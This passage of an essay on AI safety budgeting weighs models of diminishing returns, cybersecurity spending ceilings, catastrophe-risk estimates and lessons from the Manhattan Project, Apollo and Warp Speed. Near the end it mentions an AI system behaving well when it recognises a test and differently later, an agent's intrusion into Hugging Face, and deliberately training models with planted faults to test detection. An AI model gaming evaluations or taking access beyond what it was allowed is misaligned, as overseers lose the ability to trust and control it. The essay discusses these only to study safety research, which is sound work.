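where $p_0$ is the risk with no spending, $k$ is the effectiveness of the money and $x^*$ is the best amount to spend. This amount grows with the logarithm of the loss, so a tenfold rise in $L$ adds a fixed sum to the budget.

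Risk might instead fall as a power of spending, so that each doubling of the budget divides the risk by the same factor:

$$p(x) = c\,x^{-b} \quad\text{and}\quad x^* = (b\,c\,L)^{1/(1+b)}$$

If $b$ is 1, each doubling halves the risk, and the best amount grows with the square root of $L$.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the budget takes the same number of percentage points off the risk:

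$$p(x) = a - c\ln x \quad\text{and}\quad x^* = cL$$

Only here is the best amount proportional to the loss.

The numbers in this example are invented so that 10 billion dollars is the best budget in every row when 1 trillion is at stake.

| How risk falls | Best budget, 1 trillion at stake | Best budget, 10 trillion at stake | Risk that remains, before and after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 billion removes nine tenths of the remaining risk | 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.43%, then 0.04% |
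| Every doubling halves the risk | 10 billion | 32 billion | 1%, then 0.32% |
| Every doubling removes 0.7 percentage points | 10 billion | 100 billion | 5%, then 2.7% |

The budget grows most in the row where the most risk remains. In the exponential case, 20 billion dollars removes nearly all the risk, so further spending achieves little. In the logarithmic case, a good deal of risk remains after 100 billion, and another doubling would still remove 0.7 points. Doublings can't keep removing that much indefinitely, because a probability cannot fall below zero, so the best budget is proportional to the stakes only over a limited range.

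### The case for logarithmic returns

In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic in any area with many different problems to solve, such as a research field or a lobbying campaign. The argument has one version for a single problem and another for a whole field.

The first, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, concerns a problem that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Nobody knows how much work it will take, even to the nearest factor of ten. If the true cost could lie anywhere between $A$ and $B$, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, the chance of success by the time spending reaches $z$ is

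$$\frac{\ln(z/A)}{\ln(B/A)}$$

Suppose that solving a problem might cost anything from 1 billion to 1 trillion dollars, and that each doubling of spending is equally likely to solve it. The range contains about ten doublings, so going from 1 billion to 2 billion gives about a 10 per cent chance of success, and so does going from 500 billion to 1 trillion. If the problem may be impossible to solve, each chance shrinks in proportion.

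Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems in a whole field range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest problems then find about the same number at each level of difficulty, but each level costs ten times as much as the one before. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires more money than the last. The result changes little if researchers choose their problems perfectly, or know nothing about them and work on all of them at once.

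The field argument fails if solving one problem is worth far more than solving the rest. This may be true of AI safety, where solving alignment for systems much more capable than people could matter more than solving every other problem in the field. The argument about a single problem would still apply, but it describes only what to expect in advance. The actual spending might achieve nothing for years and then succeed all at once.

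Spending also stops being proportional to the stakes when there are large fixed costs. If useful research needed a secure computing centre costing 50 billion dollars, spending only 49 billion would achieve nothing. In very young fields, the best budget may rise faster than the stakes. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study in which the output of new fields grew with the square root of the number of people in them. If safety worked like that, the best budget would rise with the square of the stakes, so a tenfold rise in the stakes would justify a hundredfold rise in spending, until there was no risk left to remove.

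Logarithmic returns are thus a sensible starting assumption for people who know little about a problem. They are weak grounds for a precise budget.

### A ceiling from computer security

In 2002 the computer security economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modelled the same trade-off for a company that can pay to reduce its chance of a data breach. For two families of risk curves, they found that the company should never spend more than $1/e$, about 37 per cent, of the loss it would expect with no extra protection. The research site of the University of Maryland's business school still offers the figure to executives as a benchmark (Maryland Smith, 2026).

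Two mathematicians, Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge, later proved the rule for a much wider class of curves, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). The risk must be "log-convex" in spending, which means that each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it.

A short proof shows why this matters. Let $h$ be the proportional rate at which spending reduces the risk at the best budget $x^*$. Since $-L\,p'(x^*) = 1$ there, the remaining risk is $p(x^*) = 1/(hL)$. Earlier dollars reduced the risk at least as fast, so the original risk $p(0)$ was at least $p(x^*)\,e^{hx^*}$. Putting the two together gives

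$$\frac{x^*}{p(0)\,L} \le h x^*\,e^{-hx^*} \le \frac{1}{e}$$

because $t\,e^{-t}$ is never larger than $1/e$.

The ceiling of 37 per cent of the expected loss can fail when enough money would remove a threat completely. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed such cases, and the best budget came close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. It could come close to 100 per cent if the curve relating spending to risk was not required to have a continuous second derivative. If researchers could solve AI safety once and for all, 37 per cent might therefore be too low a ceiling.

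Jones's risk function satisfies the condition. In the baseline, an American's expected loss is 100,000 dollars and money can remove at most half of it, so the ceiling is about 18,000 dollars per person in total, or roughly 2 per cent of income a year over ten years. Jones's original answer of 15.8 per cent a year is far above this, which is further evidence of the mismatch of units.

The 37 per cent is only a maximum, and the best budget may be much lower. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an imaginary appliance maker with several databases, each worth 100 million dollars. A database with a 20 per cent chance of a breach gets 4 million dollars of protection. One with an 80 per cent chance gets only 3 million, although its expected loss is four times as large, because the example assumes that spending reduces the largest vulnerabilities fastest, leaving little to gain after the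 first 3 million.

A very high risk can even justify spending nothing. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) examines one of Gordon and Loeb's curves, on which spending barely reduces the chance of a breach that is almost certain. With 10 million dollars at stake and a typical value for the effectiveness of spending, the best budget is about 1.8 million dollars when the chance of a breach is 50 per cent, but zero when it is 2 per cent or 90 per cent. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, whatever anybody does, has no reason to favour a large safety budget.

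Gordon and Loeb's original model also counts only the company's own losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later extension that applies the 37 per cent to the losses of everyone affected. The difference is very large for AI, because nearly all the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out that the original model also assumes the threat stays the same and the company decides only once. The risk from AI changes as the systems become more capable.

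### Matching AI safety to the military budget

Lee applies proportionality directly in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers. It compares an American military budget of about $800 billion with roughly $0.1 billion for AI safety. Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI safety must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. If the military risk is at most an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, as Lee supposes, the government would have to put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI below 0.001 per cent. Most groups of experts and forecasters put it above 2 per cent.

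The spending figures are out of date. The nine foundations expect to give nearly 1.8 billion dollars in 2026, which makes the ratio about 440 to one. It is still a huge gap, but the letter's inference has a more basic problem. A government divides its money well when the last dollar does equal good in both places. For two risks, this means

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} = \frac{\eta_1\,p_1 L_1}{\eta_2\,p_2 L_2}$$

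where $\eta$ is again the elasticity of risk to spending. Budgets should match expected losses only if the two elasticities are equal. Lee assumes this in a footnote. Commenters on the letter objected that the size of a risk does not show how much more money would reduce it, and one asked what the money would buy.

Lee reasonably answers that even if safety spending has a 50 per cent chance of being useless, it also has a 50 per cent chance of working about as well as military spending. That makes it about half as effective on average, which does not come close to justifying an 8,000-fold difference. Kwa (2023) supports this in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. He argues that the claim that one problem is 100 times easier to make progress on than another is a strong one, because it requires an unusually easy problem, returns far from logarithmic,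 or a problem that nobody has a feasible plan for.

Kwa's argument does not settle the dispute, because Lee's critics believe that AI safety has no feasible plan. But it does help show what the letter can support. If the two expected losses were equal and the elasticity for AI safety were a hundredth of the military one, the formula would give AI safety 8 billion dollars a year. That is more than four times what the nine foundations expect to give, but only a hundredth of what Lee's principle would require.

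The comparison has two further weaknesses. The formula uses the risks that remain after the spending, and the risk of invasion is low partly because the United States already spends 800 billion dollars a year on defence. Military budgets also pay for influence abroad and jobs at home, so they are a poor measure of what a government would pay to prevent a catastrophe.

### How likely a catastrophe is

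All these calculations need a probability, and estimates differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.1 per cent and 0.38 per cent. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for extinction-level harm was 5 per cent.

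These estimates predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might answer quite differently now. More recent work has not produced firmer estimates. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, writes that little empirical evidence exists for assessing catastrophic risks from AI, and recommends that analysts also use methods for describing uncertainty that do not rely on a single probability.

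The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability using past cases, theory or personal judgement, and that all three fail here. Nothing like extinction from AI has happened, so there are no past cases to use. Theory can give the odds of an asteroid impact, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Personal judgements vary enormously. Even within the tournament, a high estimate from the experts was at least 100 times a low one from the superforecasters.

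A good forecasting record does not show whose estimates of rare dangers to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it accurately, while the other does the same except that they never report a figure below 1 per cent. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers throughout a career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field.

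This is a strong case against treating 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent as a measurement. The claim that hardly any evidence could change forecasters' minds is less convincing now, because incidents such as the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face are small examples of the loss of control that forecasters were trying to imagine. However, these incidents do not show how likely extinction is.

Even a decision to spend nothing implies an estimate of the risk, so refusing to use a number does not avoid the problem. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years has to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points to break even. If that spending removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were at least 0.85 per cent. Anyone who rejects it on cost-benefit grounds must think that the risk is lower than this or that the money would achieve less. The threshold lies between the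 superforecasters' estimate and the experts', so the unreliability of these estimates matters a great deal for a budget of this size.

The exact probability of catastrophe matters less for smaller budgets. A programme costing 10 billion dollars in total that removed only a hundredth of the risk would break even if the risk were about 0.03 per cent, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' median estimate. Such spending also comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which is policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They most oppose restricting AI development. A reader replied that the estimates could be wrong in either direction, so policies should also do well if the risk is high. Bengio similarly argues that, with so much at stake, the lack of a quantitative model of the risk is a reason to study and reduce it.

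### Several catastrophes at once

Other dangers besides AI might also deserve a few per cent of national income. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that governments cannot assess such large projects one at a time. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless they are averted. Society would give up 40 per cent of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert either one alone. It would give up only 60 per cent to avert both, because each further sacrifice hurts more when people have less left.

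Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since its benefit of 40 per cent exceeds its cost. But once society has paid for one, the other is worth only a third of what remains, which is less than its cost. The best policy is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

Martin and Pindyck also used rough figures to assess seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Each was worth averting when considered alone. When all seven were considered together, five were worth averting under one assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and four under another. Climate change was among the four but not the five. AI was not one of the seven dangers, and adding it could change which of the others are worth averting.

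The result matters mainly for very large projects. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well when costs are tiny compared with the economy and there are not too many projects. Safety spending at 0.006 per cent of American output does not noticeably reduce the money available for pandemics. A programme costing 5 per cent would, so its supporters need to compare it with other uses of the money.

### The value of surviving this century

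Other dangers also affect how much humanity gains by surviving AI. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this to challenge the enormous values that longtermists give to reducing existential risk. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, $r$, in every century, and that each century it survives has value $v$. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = \frac{v\,(1-r)}{r}$$

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to five, a gain of one century. The gain is the same whether the risk is 20 per cent or 1 per cent, because a higher risk makes protection more useful now but shortens the future it protects. So people who are very pessimistic about existential risk cannot assume that reducing it this century has astronomical value.

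Longtermists usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that later centuries will be much safer. If the risk fell to 0.1 per cent per century after this one, removing a 20 per cent risk now would be worth 200 centuries instead of one. The case for astronomical value therefore depends on safety lasting a long time. Well-designed AI might make that possible by helping to prevent other disasters, but this claim needs its own evidence. Thorstad's argument weakens calculations like Jones's baseline much less, because they count only people alive today.

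### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If the future really is astronomically valuable, spending in proportion to the stakes would let almost any project with a faint connection to human survival claim a larger budget than health or education. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, notes that the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years. If 8 billion people were alive at a time and each lived for 80 years, there would be about 100 million billion future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 100,000 lives on average, worth 1 trillion dollars at the usual rate of 10 million dollars per life.

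Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and critics often compare it with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio replies that a 5 per cent risk is not tiny, and that the argument for AI safety does not depend on infinite losses. This is a good answer about the size of the risk, but the probability that matters for a budget is the chance that the money will prevent the catastrophe. A programme that removed a thousandth of a 5 per cent risk would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. That chance is small, but governments regularly pay to reduce risks of about that size on the roads.

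Diminishing returns also limit how much higher stakes can raise a budget. In the exponential example, making the loss a million times larger raises the best budget only from 10 billion dollars to 70 billion. With logarithmic returns, the budget would grow much more. But the risk in that example would reach zero at about 1.5 trillion dollars, so no loss could justify spending more.

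## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

Supporters of a mobilisation on AI safety often cite three American programmes. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, Apollo landed people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed helped companies develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines. In each case the government paid extra to get a technical result sooner. Whether the same approach would work for AI safety depends on how the money produced that speed, and on what each programme already had when it began.

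### Cost, workforce and results

Deborah Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a Congressional Research Service report, compares the first two programmes for American legislators. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is the best official account of the vaccine programme's first months. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) takes its workforce figures from a once-secret personnel report, and NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives the agency's workforce at the height of Apollo.

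| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build an atomic bomb | Land Americans on the Moon and return them safely | Produce 300 million doses of safe, effective vaccine, the first by January 2021 |
| Duration | 1942 to 1946 | 1960 to 1973 | Began in May 2020 |
| Total cost | 2.2 billion dollars (22 billion in 2008 money) | 19.4 billion dollars (98 billion in 2008 money) | About 13 billion dollars by the end of 2020 |
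| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 | About 433,000 | Mostly staff of six vaccine companies and their suppliers |
| Result | First test in July 1945, two bombs dropped on Japan in August | First landing in July 1969, five more by December 1972 | Two vaccines in use by December 2020, but fewer doses than planned |

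The percentages for Warp Speed are its $13 billion as a share of US GDP (about $21 trillion) and of federal spending (about $6.6 trillion) in 2020.

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 per cent of GDP, which would now be about 116 billion dollars a year. That is more than 60 times what the nine foundations expect to give to AI safety in 2026, and close to the 100 billion that Jones calls straightforward to justify. But 0.4 per cent is less than a tenth of 5 per cent, and neither programme stayed at its peak for long. None of the three programmes is a precedent for spending several per cent of national income on one technical goal.

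Official accounts, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, show that the Manhattan Project spent 939 million dollars in 1944 and only 281 million in 1946, although Stine gives 1946 as the peak year. Estimates of Apollo's cost depend on what they include. The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022) gives 25.8 billion dollars with facilities and overheads, and its *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives an inflation-adjusted 338 billion for the whole lunar effort.

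### How the Manhattan Project bought time

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which chemists identified only in 1941. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the rest of the uranium, so engineers had to separate it using a tiny difference in mass. With the equipment of 1940, one machine would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram, according to the Department of Energy's official history (2010).

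By May 1942 the project's scientific leaders were considering four methods, three for separating uranium and one for making plutonium in a reactor. They could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and took the other three straight to full-scale plants, skipping the small pilot plants that engineers normally use to find faults.

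On 1 December 1942, General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building a plutonium plant. The plant depended on a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team first achieved the next day. DuPont thought there was little chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945.

The scientists told Groves that their estimate of how much material a bomb would need was correct within a factor of ten. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes the rule that Groves adopted, which was to "build both" when there was one good method and one promising method.

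The rule saved the project in 1944. None of the uranium plants was enriching the metal enough. Tests had also shown that plutonium would not work in the main bomb design, a "gun" that fires one piece of material into another, because the reaction would start too early. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, moved its resources to implosion, a different design that a small group had been studying as a backup.

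Groves also ordered a new uranium plant using thermal diffusion, a method the project had rejected earlier, and gave the builders 90 days. The plant could enrich uranium only slightly, but its product could feed the two larger plants. It cost about 16 million dollars, compared with 512 million and 478 million for the others, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Lenfle concludes that earlier writers had misread the case by treating the methods as competitors. Much of the benefit came from combining methods and reviving old ones when the plan failed.

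This speed was expensive. The first cost estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, and the final bill was about fifteen times as large. Skipping the pilot plants led to repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting once the full-scale plants started up.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on production rather than research. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein estimates that the two production sites took about 80 per cent of it and Los Alamos only 4 per cent. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project's factories and payroll were comparable in size to those of the American car industry by the end of the war. About half a million people worked on the project at some point, and during construction of the plutonium site around a fifth of the workers left every month. Groves could keep replacing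 builders at that rate, but no one could have replaced nuclear physicists so quickly.

### Why parallel bets pay

Suppose that each method has a 30 per cent chance of working, that the methods succeed or fail independently, and that one success is enough. The chance that at least one of $n$ methods works is

$$1 - 0.7^n$$

This is 30 per cent for one attempt, 66 per cent for three and 88 per cent for six.

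Trying the methods one after another would give the same chance of success but take longer. If each attempt takes two years, three in sequence could take six years, while three in parallel take two. The sequence is cheaper because the government can stop after the first success, so on average it would pay for 2.2 attempts instead of three. Running them in parallel therefore costs about 37 per cent more and finishes up to four years earlier. The extra cost is worth paying only when speed matters, as it does in a war.

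The return on extra attempts falls quickly. The second adds 21 percentage points to the chance of success and the sixth only 5. In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, concluded that attempts beyond the third or fourth add little. Larger stakes justify more attempts, but not in proportion. If each attempt costs 1 billion dollars, the best number is four when success is worth 10 billion and ten when it is worth 100 billion.

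Independence between the methods matters even more. Suppose they all rely on one assumption, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each has a 60 per cent chance of working if it is. A single method then has a 30 per cent chance of working, but the chance that at least one of several works is much lower than if the methods were independent.

| Attempts | Chance of success if independent | Chance of success with a shared assumption |
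|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 6 | 88% | 50% |

If every attempt relies on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true, more attempts cannot raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. A funder should therefore look for methods that would fail for different reasons.

### Operation Warp Speed

Warp Speed supported six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. The first delivers genetic instructions as messenger RNA, the second uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions, and the third injects a purified protein. According to GAO, only the protein method had a track record in licensed vaccines. All six vaccines taught the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein, so they might all have failed if that had been the wrong target.

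Vaccine developers usually finish one stage before they pay for the next, since each stage is expensive and many candidates fail. Under Operation Warp Speed, the government carried some of the financial risk of not waiting. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and they began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, they would have thrown the finished doses away.

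The government also used advance purchase, agreeing to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. GAO lists production contracts for all six vaccines dating from July to November 2020, before American regulators had authorised any of them. The government agreed to pay Pfizer 1.95 billion dollars for 100 million doses, but only if regulators allowed the vaccine's use. Such an agreement leaves the risk of failure with the company but guarantees a customer if the product succeeds, whereas paying for a factory in advance moves the risk to the taxpayer.

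Operation Warp Speed's 13 billion dollars was a risk worth taking, because the pandemic was costing the United States about 70 billion dollars of output a month. Recovering a fifth of one month's losses would have covered the spending.

Warp Speed saved time without sacrificing evidence that the vaccines worked. Every company still tested its vaccine for safety in a small group before starting a large trial. The two vaccines authorised in December 2020, from Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna, showed about 95 per cent efficacy in trials that followed participants for about two months after vaccination. Both were authorised less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, considerably faster than any earlier vaccine in the United States.

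Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit, because the first American trial had begun by the end of March 2020, before the programme existed. Money could not remove every delay. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what the two authorised suppliers had agreed to deliver by the end of March. Some materials that had previously arrived within a week took 4 to 12 weeks. The government used its legal powers to put vaccine makers' supply orders ahead of other customers' orders. Trained staff were so scarce that officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control at two factories.

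### Apollo

Apollo depended less on rival methods than on dividing one enormous job among many organisations. NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966, while its contractors' workforce rose from 36,500 to 376,700 in five years, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. About 20,000 firms and 200 universities and colleges took part.

A single measurable goal made this possible. Once NASA had decided how to reach the Moon, it could work out what the rocket, the crew's spacecraft and the lander each had to do, and give each contractor a specification to meet. Engineers could then test the parts separately and together. The Saturn V rockets cost $6.4 billion, about a third of Stine's total.

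Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, gives a rough idea of how much Apollo's speed added to its cost. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that Apollo cost about 290 billion dollars in 2025 money up to its first landing, and expects Artemis to have spent about 105 billion by its own. Speed explains only part of the difference, because Artemis can use what engineers learned from Apollo.

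Apollo also shrank quickly once the hardest work was over. By 1969, the year of the first landing, NASA's total workforce had fallen by 190,000.

### What the programmes had when they started

In all three cases, the large sums came after scientists had a good reason to expect success. The American government first paid for atomic research in February 1940, when it spent $6,000. Fermi had written in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", and two official reviews in mid-1941 gave no assurance of early military use. Britain's MAUD committee then calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. American leaders confirmed the main conclusions and began to plan an industrial-scale project. If the government had spent billions in 1940, it might have built the wrong plants.

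Apollo's engineers knew that rockets could carry people into space, because the Soviet Union had put a man in orbit weeks before President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. When Operation Warp Speed began, scientists already had the virus's genetic code and a likely target for vaccines.

Each programme also had a clear test of success. The bomb had to explode, the astronauts had to return from the Moon, and vaccinated people in a trial had to fall ill less often than unvaccinated people.

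All three programs could also recruit trained people. The Manhattan Project drew on university physicists, many of them refugees from Europe, and on large industrial firms. Apollo drew on aircraft and missile manufacturers, and Warp Speed on established vaccine companies.

Finally, each project had leaders who could make decisions and enforce them. The first head of the bomb project had delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted urgently. His successor, Groves, secured it within two days of taking over, along with a higher priority for scarce materials. NASA had similar control over Apollo, and the Defense and Health departments ran Warp Speed together.

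### Large spending without these conditions

The Strategic Defense Initiative shows what can happen when a programme starts without a known solution. President Reagan announced it in 1983, aiming to make nuclear missiles useless by shooting them down. The United States spent about 30 billion dollars over the next decade on lasers, interceptors, sensors and computing. When the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993, the shield Reagan had described did not exist.

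Some of the necessary technology was far from ready. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel concluded that at least another decade of research was needed to judge whether laser and particle-beam weapons could stop missiles. Attackers could also respond with decoys or extra missiles, which might cost less than the defences against them.

Testing was a deeper problem. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could ever trust the software. It would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war, against an enemy trying to defeat it, and no peacetime test could reproduce those conditions.

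Later missile defences used some of the programme's research, and its supporters believe that it put useful pressure on the Soviet Union. It never received as large a share of GDP as Apollo, so a bigger budget might have produced better interceptors. But more money would not have made possible the realistic test that Parnas considered necessary.

Stine's third case, American research on energy technology, failed to match the Manhattan Project or Apollo even though it cost more than either, at 118 billion dollars in 2008 money over 35 years. It fell short because the government wanted energy that was diverse in source, commercially viable and clean, aims that sometimes conflicted, and because companies and consumers had to choose to use the results. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* point out that the bomb and the Moon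 landing had a single customer, the government, and did not depend on wide adoption.

AI safety has the same adoption problem. Casper and Mindermann observe that developers often leave existing safety methods unused, as one would expect when the organisation paying for the research does not control the products.

### Two different lessons for AI

Hammond chose the Manhattan Project as a template because its purpose was to master a dangerous technology instead of slowing it down. In his post for the Foundation for American Innovation, he argues that companies have little reason to train models that would be scientifically revealing but commercially useless. A government could pay for those, and for models that are less capable but easier to understand. This is a sensible use of public money, since it buys knowledge the market would not supply. It also carries the original project's main danger,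 because the government would be building the same technology it considers dangerous.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as the model for a national programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. A congressional commission had earlier called for a Manhattan-style effort. They argue that secrecy and military control would destroy public trust and encourage a race with China, and that an open, civilian programme could spread the benefits through schools, hospitals and small businesses.

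Their warning about secrecy has good historical support. Wellerstein describes how secrecy kept Congress from examining the bomb project while costs rose to five times the $400 million Roosevelt first approved. It also hid a change of purpose. The scientists had wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using one, but planners came to assume that the United States would use it, and the target became Japan. Soviet spies penetrated the project despite the secrecy.

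Apollo is a weaker model of peaceful cooperation than Chessen and Martell suggest. Congress funded it because the Soviet Union was ahead in space, and many Americans saw it as expensive Cold War propaganda. Chessen and Martell's proposal is mainly a plan to develop and spread AI. Safety and security research is one of its seven parts, alongside more electricity, better data and wider use of AI. Most of its budget would therefore fall outside AI safety, and some would pay for capability research.

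### The mistaken atomic race

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belfield (2022) points out that Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942, six months before Roosevelt approved full-scale production. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

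German physicists continued reactor research. Physics Today's *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* describes Werner Heisenberg's B-VIII experiment, in which researchers lowered 664 uranium cubes into a pit of heavy water. The experiment never achieved a sustained chain reaction, which Fermi's team had achieved in 1942.

The Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it disappeared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then the factories were running, and the people in charge had a new use for the bomb.

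Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. This is speculation, because other governments might have started their own projects after the war. A reader objected that starting the project was right given what people knew, since a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe. Belfield largely agrees about that decision, but the case against continuing after 1944 is much stronger.

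Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but in 1961 it found only four. Earlier, American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Belfield offers the mistaken races as warnings and does not claim they are typical.

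With AI, the danger depends on what a programme builds. If China turned out not to be racing, research on controlling AI systems would still be useful, but a crash programme to build more powerful systems before China did would have created the danger early and for no reason. Belfield therefore recommends checking whether a rival is really racing, for example by tracking its computing facilities and whether its leading researchers have stopped publishing. A safety programme that builds powerful models should also decide in advance what evidence would make it stop.

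### Which conditions AI safety meets

AI safety has far fewer trained people than the industries that Apollo and Warp Speed could call on. It also has no single authority. Several companies in competing countries build the most advanced systems, and even Hammond's project could compel only the companies under American jurisdiction.

The science is also incomplete. Researchers have methods that make present systems safer, but they have no equivalent of the MAUD calculation to show that a particular approach should work for systems much more capable than people. The field looks more like atomic research in 1940 than in 1942. Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, argued in 1959 that when time is not pressing, it is better to do more background research before starting development. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years would answer that time is pressing. That is a good reason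 to fund several lines of research at once, but a weaker reason to build the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's factories.

Spending on AI safety would also have to buy different things. Much of the Manhattan Project's budget went on construction, which can expand quickly. The nearest equivalent in AI is building data centres. These could support much more safety research, but using them to train larger models would also be capability research.

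AI safety differs most from these projects in having no clear overall test. Success would mean that a catastrophe did not happen, and nobody could be sure that the spending had prevented it. Nobody can set off an AI takeover to see whether the safeguards hold, just as nobody could stage a nuclear war to test the missile-defence software that Parnas criticised. Tests on ordinary tasks are useful, but a system that recognises it is being tested might behave well during the test and differently later.

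Parallel bets lose much of their value without a good test. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a paper by the management researchers Abernathy and Rosenbloom, describes the strategy as continuing several approaches "until a clear choice can be made". Suppose again that six safety methods each have a 30 per cent chance of working, and that a test passes every method that works but also half of those that do not. At least one method will almost certainly pass, but if the developer picks at random from those that pass, the chance that it works is only about 46 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if the test were perfect. With three methods the chance would be 44 per cent, so paying for the other three would achieve almost nothing, and a better test would be worth far more than another six methods.

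Good tests are already possible for some parts of AI safety. Hammond supports the researcher Paul Christiano's idea of deliberately training AI systems to behave badly. Researchers know what fault they have planted, so they can measure which methods find it. Such tests may still mislead if faults that arise by accident are harder to detect. A laboratory can test its computer security in a similar way by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal a model.

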